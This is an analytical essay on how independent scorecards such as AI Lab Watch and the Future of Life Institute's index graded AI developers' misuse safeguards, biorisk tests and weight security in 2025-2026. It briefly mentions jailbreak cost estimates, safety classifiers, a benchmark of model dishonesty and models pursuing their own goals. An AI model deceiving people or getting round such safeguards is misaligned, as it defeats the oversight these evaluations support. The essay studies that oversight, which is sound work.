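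A reader defended high pass marks, arguing that current tests don't require models to keep track of long tasks or learn as they go, so a model can score well and still be of little practical use. This is reasonable for laboratory work, which can take months, but the companies could have made the argument themselves and said what evidence would overturn it. The reader also couldn't see why Anthropic considered Opus 4 potentially dangerous but not Sonnet 4.

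A separate review, Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, supports part of the criticism. Epoch AI found that automatically graded question sets made up about 80% of Google's biological risk tests, half of OpenAI's and 40% of Anthropic's. Models quickly reach top scores on such tests, and it is unclear what those scores mean for real danger. Epoch AI still thought Anthropic was largely justified in activating ASL-3, since better evidence might require harder tests.

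Stein-Perlman didn't expect test results to have much effect on companies' decisions about safeguards. He was at least partly wrong, because Google added protections to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think that summer after its tests set off an alert.

### AI Lab Watch on the new safeguards

By late August all four developers were relying on safeguards, and Stein-Perlman assessed them in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing*. He wrote that OpenAI, and "especially Anthropic", had published a reasonable classifier-based plan and decent evidence that their safeguards were fairly robust. In his view, neither had published a full, valid safety case.

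He didn't list what was missing, but obvious candidates are Anthropic's threat models and how often OpenAI's layers failed on the same request, neither of which the companies published. He also noted that some companies' safeguards seemed adequate when switched on, but that it was unclear whether they were always on.

He found almost no information in Google's report, which didn't mention that Google used classifiers to block harmful answers. He called xAI's claims about its filters and refusals dubious.

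These judgments fit the documents well, though "decent evidence" is a little generous to OpenAI, given its claim that users "cannot cause severe harm".

He thought companies should already meet level 3 of RAND's security scale for protecting model weights, because criminals might steal a model and publish it. He considered Anthropic's protection adequate if its claims were true, but objected to the exclusion of insiders. He presumed that Anthropic had narrowed its standard because it couldn't meet the old one, but offered no direct evidence. He guessed that OpenAI was slightly above level 2. He found Google's claim to meet level 2 "totally credible", but thought level 2 wasn't enough.

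Stein-Perlman found xAI's security claim the least believable. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* (2025) cites a report, published the day xAI made the claim, that the company had accidentally made hundreds of thousands of Grok conversations public. A week later, Elon Musk said that an engineer had taken xAI's entire code. The leaked conversations are weak evidence of how well xAI protects its model weights. The engineer's alleged copying is more relevant, because someone who could copy all the code might also have been able to reach the weights.

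Stein-Perlman also considered misuse through a developer's own service a smaller problem than stolen weights and models that pursue their own goals. He argued that companies largely know how to prevent such misuse, and that their safeguards only have to stop a model from being more helpful than openly available or stolen ones. He expected everyone to notice serious misuse before it became catastrophic, and companies could then stop offering the models widely. This last argument is weak for biology, because the first successful attack could be catastrophic.

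### Two views of xAI's numbers

Graders sometimes drew different conclusions from the same document. In Winter 2025, the Future of Life Institute gave xAI some credit for "quantitative thresholds" but objected that xAI hadn't explained how crossing one would affect its decisions. Stein-Perlman complained that the final version of xAI's framework had dropped the draft's thresholds for test results.

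Both were right, because Stein-Perlman meant limits on Grok's abilities and the institute meant limits on its behaviour. Besides the 1-in-20 rule, xAI required Grok to be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. In *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, Stein-Perlman argued that MASK had almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. A grader who rewards measurable limits may therefore give credit for one that has little to do with the main danger.

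Still, outsiders can tell when a company breaks a precise rule. AI Lab Watch pointed out from xAI's own documents that the company violated its August framework almost immediately, when it released Grok Code Fast 1. The Information later reported the violation.

### What the scorecards can miss

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't easily distinguish a company with poor safeguards from one that discloses little about good ones. It relies mainly on public information, has to assume that company reports are true, and can't assess how well companies protect their model weights. Google, for example, could have had excellent safeguards on Deep Think without getting much credit for them.

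Another problem with grading policies is that a draft can score the same as a policy in force. In summer 2025, xAI's draft safety framework and Google's active one both got a D+. They shouldn't have counted equally as evidence of safety, because an attacker faces only the protections that are running.

Small differences between grades mean very little. OpenAI fell from C+ to C between Winter 2025 and Summer 2026 because its score dropped by 0.03 points, from 2.31 to 2.28. In the Winter edition, as few as three experts could grade an area. If one of three gave a C instead of a B, the average for that area would fall by a third of a point, about one step on the grading scale, and the overall score would fall by about 0.06. The institute keeps individual grades private, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed.

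The panel also changes between editions. Anthropic's grade for risk assessment rose from C+ to B between the two 2025 editions, although its latest assessment lacked the kind of human trial that reviewers had praised in the first edition. The grade fell back to C+ in 2026, after two experts had left the panel and one had joined. New evidence and the change of graders may each explain some of this movement.

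The scorecards share material, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent assessments would be. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's criteria and AI Lab Watch's list of safety research, and SaferAI also supplied evidence for the 2026 edition of the institute's scorecard.

FAR.AI's July 2026 estimates of the cost of jailbreaking each developer's model matched AI Lab Watch's September 2025 misuse ranking, except that they didn't separate Anthropic from OpenAI. This is weak support for the ranking, because a match this close among four companies would happen by chance about one time in twelve, and FAR.AI tested newer models.

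The 2026 index was much less informative on this point because it gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google the same grade for risk assessment, a C+. FAR.AI estimated that breaking the best-protected models would cost more than 40 times as much as breaking Google's. The index wasn't designed to measure that difference, but a reader choosing the safest product might assume it was.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) has a narrower scope than the scorecards that grade whole companies. It compares model reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind with STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, and shows which details of those tests each company left out. A similar standard for safeguards would be more useful than another overall grade.

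### Ties to the companies, and their replies

Stein-Perlman, one of the graders, says he worries that future AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that several of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers share significant concerns about advanced AI, and that the institute has long advocated aggressive action. People with those views may grade harshly, but that alone wouldn't explain why they rank one company above another.

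The institute scores companies partly on whether they cooperate with it. In Winter 2025, two of the ten items under information sharing were whether a company had answered the institute's survey and whether it had endorsed the institute's statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until it is shown to be safe. Neither item is much evidence about a company's misuse safeguards.

The institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest, but the Center for AI Safety, which ran benchmarks for the Winter edition, has a tie to xAI. Nolan reported that Dan Hendrycks, a director of the center, advises the company. The benchmarks included tests of jailbreak resistance and bioweapon misuse. There is no sign that the tie helped xAI, which got an F in the area that used those benchmarks.

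The developers have mostly responded by filling in the survey. OpenAI and xAI answered it in summer 2025, but Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not. All four answered that winter, and all but xAI answered in 2026.

Public replies about the grades are scarcer. Stein-Perlman wrote that xAI hadn't responded to his criticism of its framework. Axios quoted one objection to the 2026 index, from the French developer Mistral, which had come last. Mistral argued that the index penalises companies that let customers download a model and add their own protections. That is a fair complaint about some of the criteria, but those customers can also choose not to add any protections.

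Stein-Perlman wrote in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and saw the site mostly as a collection of information. One reader considered the percentages guesswork, asked him to drop them, and questioned what a score of 100% would mean. Other readers found the numbers useful for finding the largest differences between companies.

### Whether poor ratings changed anything

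The clearest effect was on companies' survey responses. After the institute criticised companies for keeping their whistleblowing policies private, Anthropic and Google DeepMind shared details of theirs in the next round. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey was influencing discussions inside companies, although he has an interest in saying so.

It is hard to find a misuse safeguard document that changed because of a rating. In its July 2025 AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute urged xAI to strengthen its draft framework and publish its test results. xAI published a final framework and test results that August, but xAI had already promised the framework, and others were criticising it too, so the index was at most one influence.

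xAI moved the opposite way on measurable thresholds. The institute asked for them that winter, and the following June xAI removed the one it had for biological and chemical misuse. The institute had also asked Anthropic to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones, and it repeated the request in 2026, after Anthropic had rewritten its whole policy.
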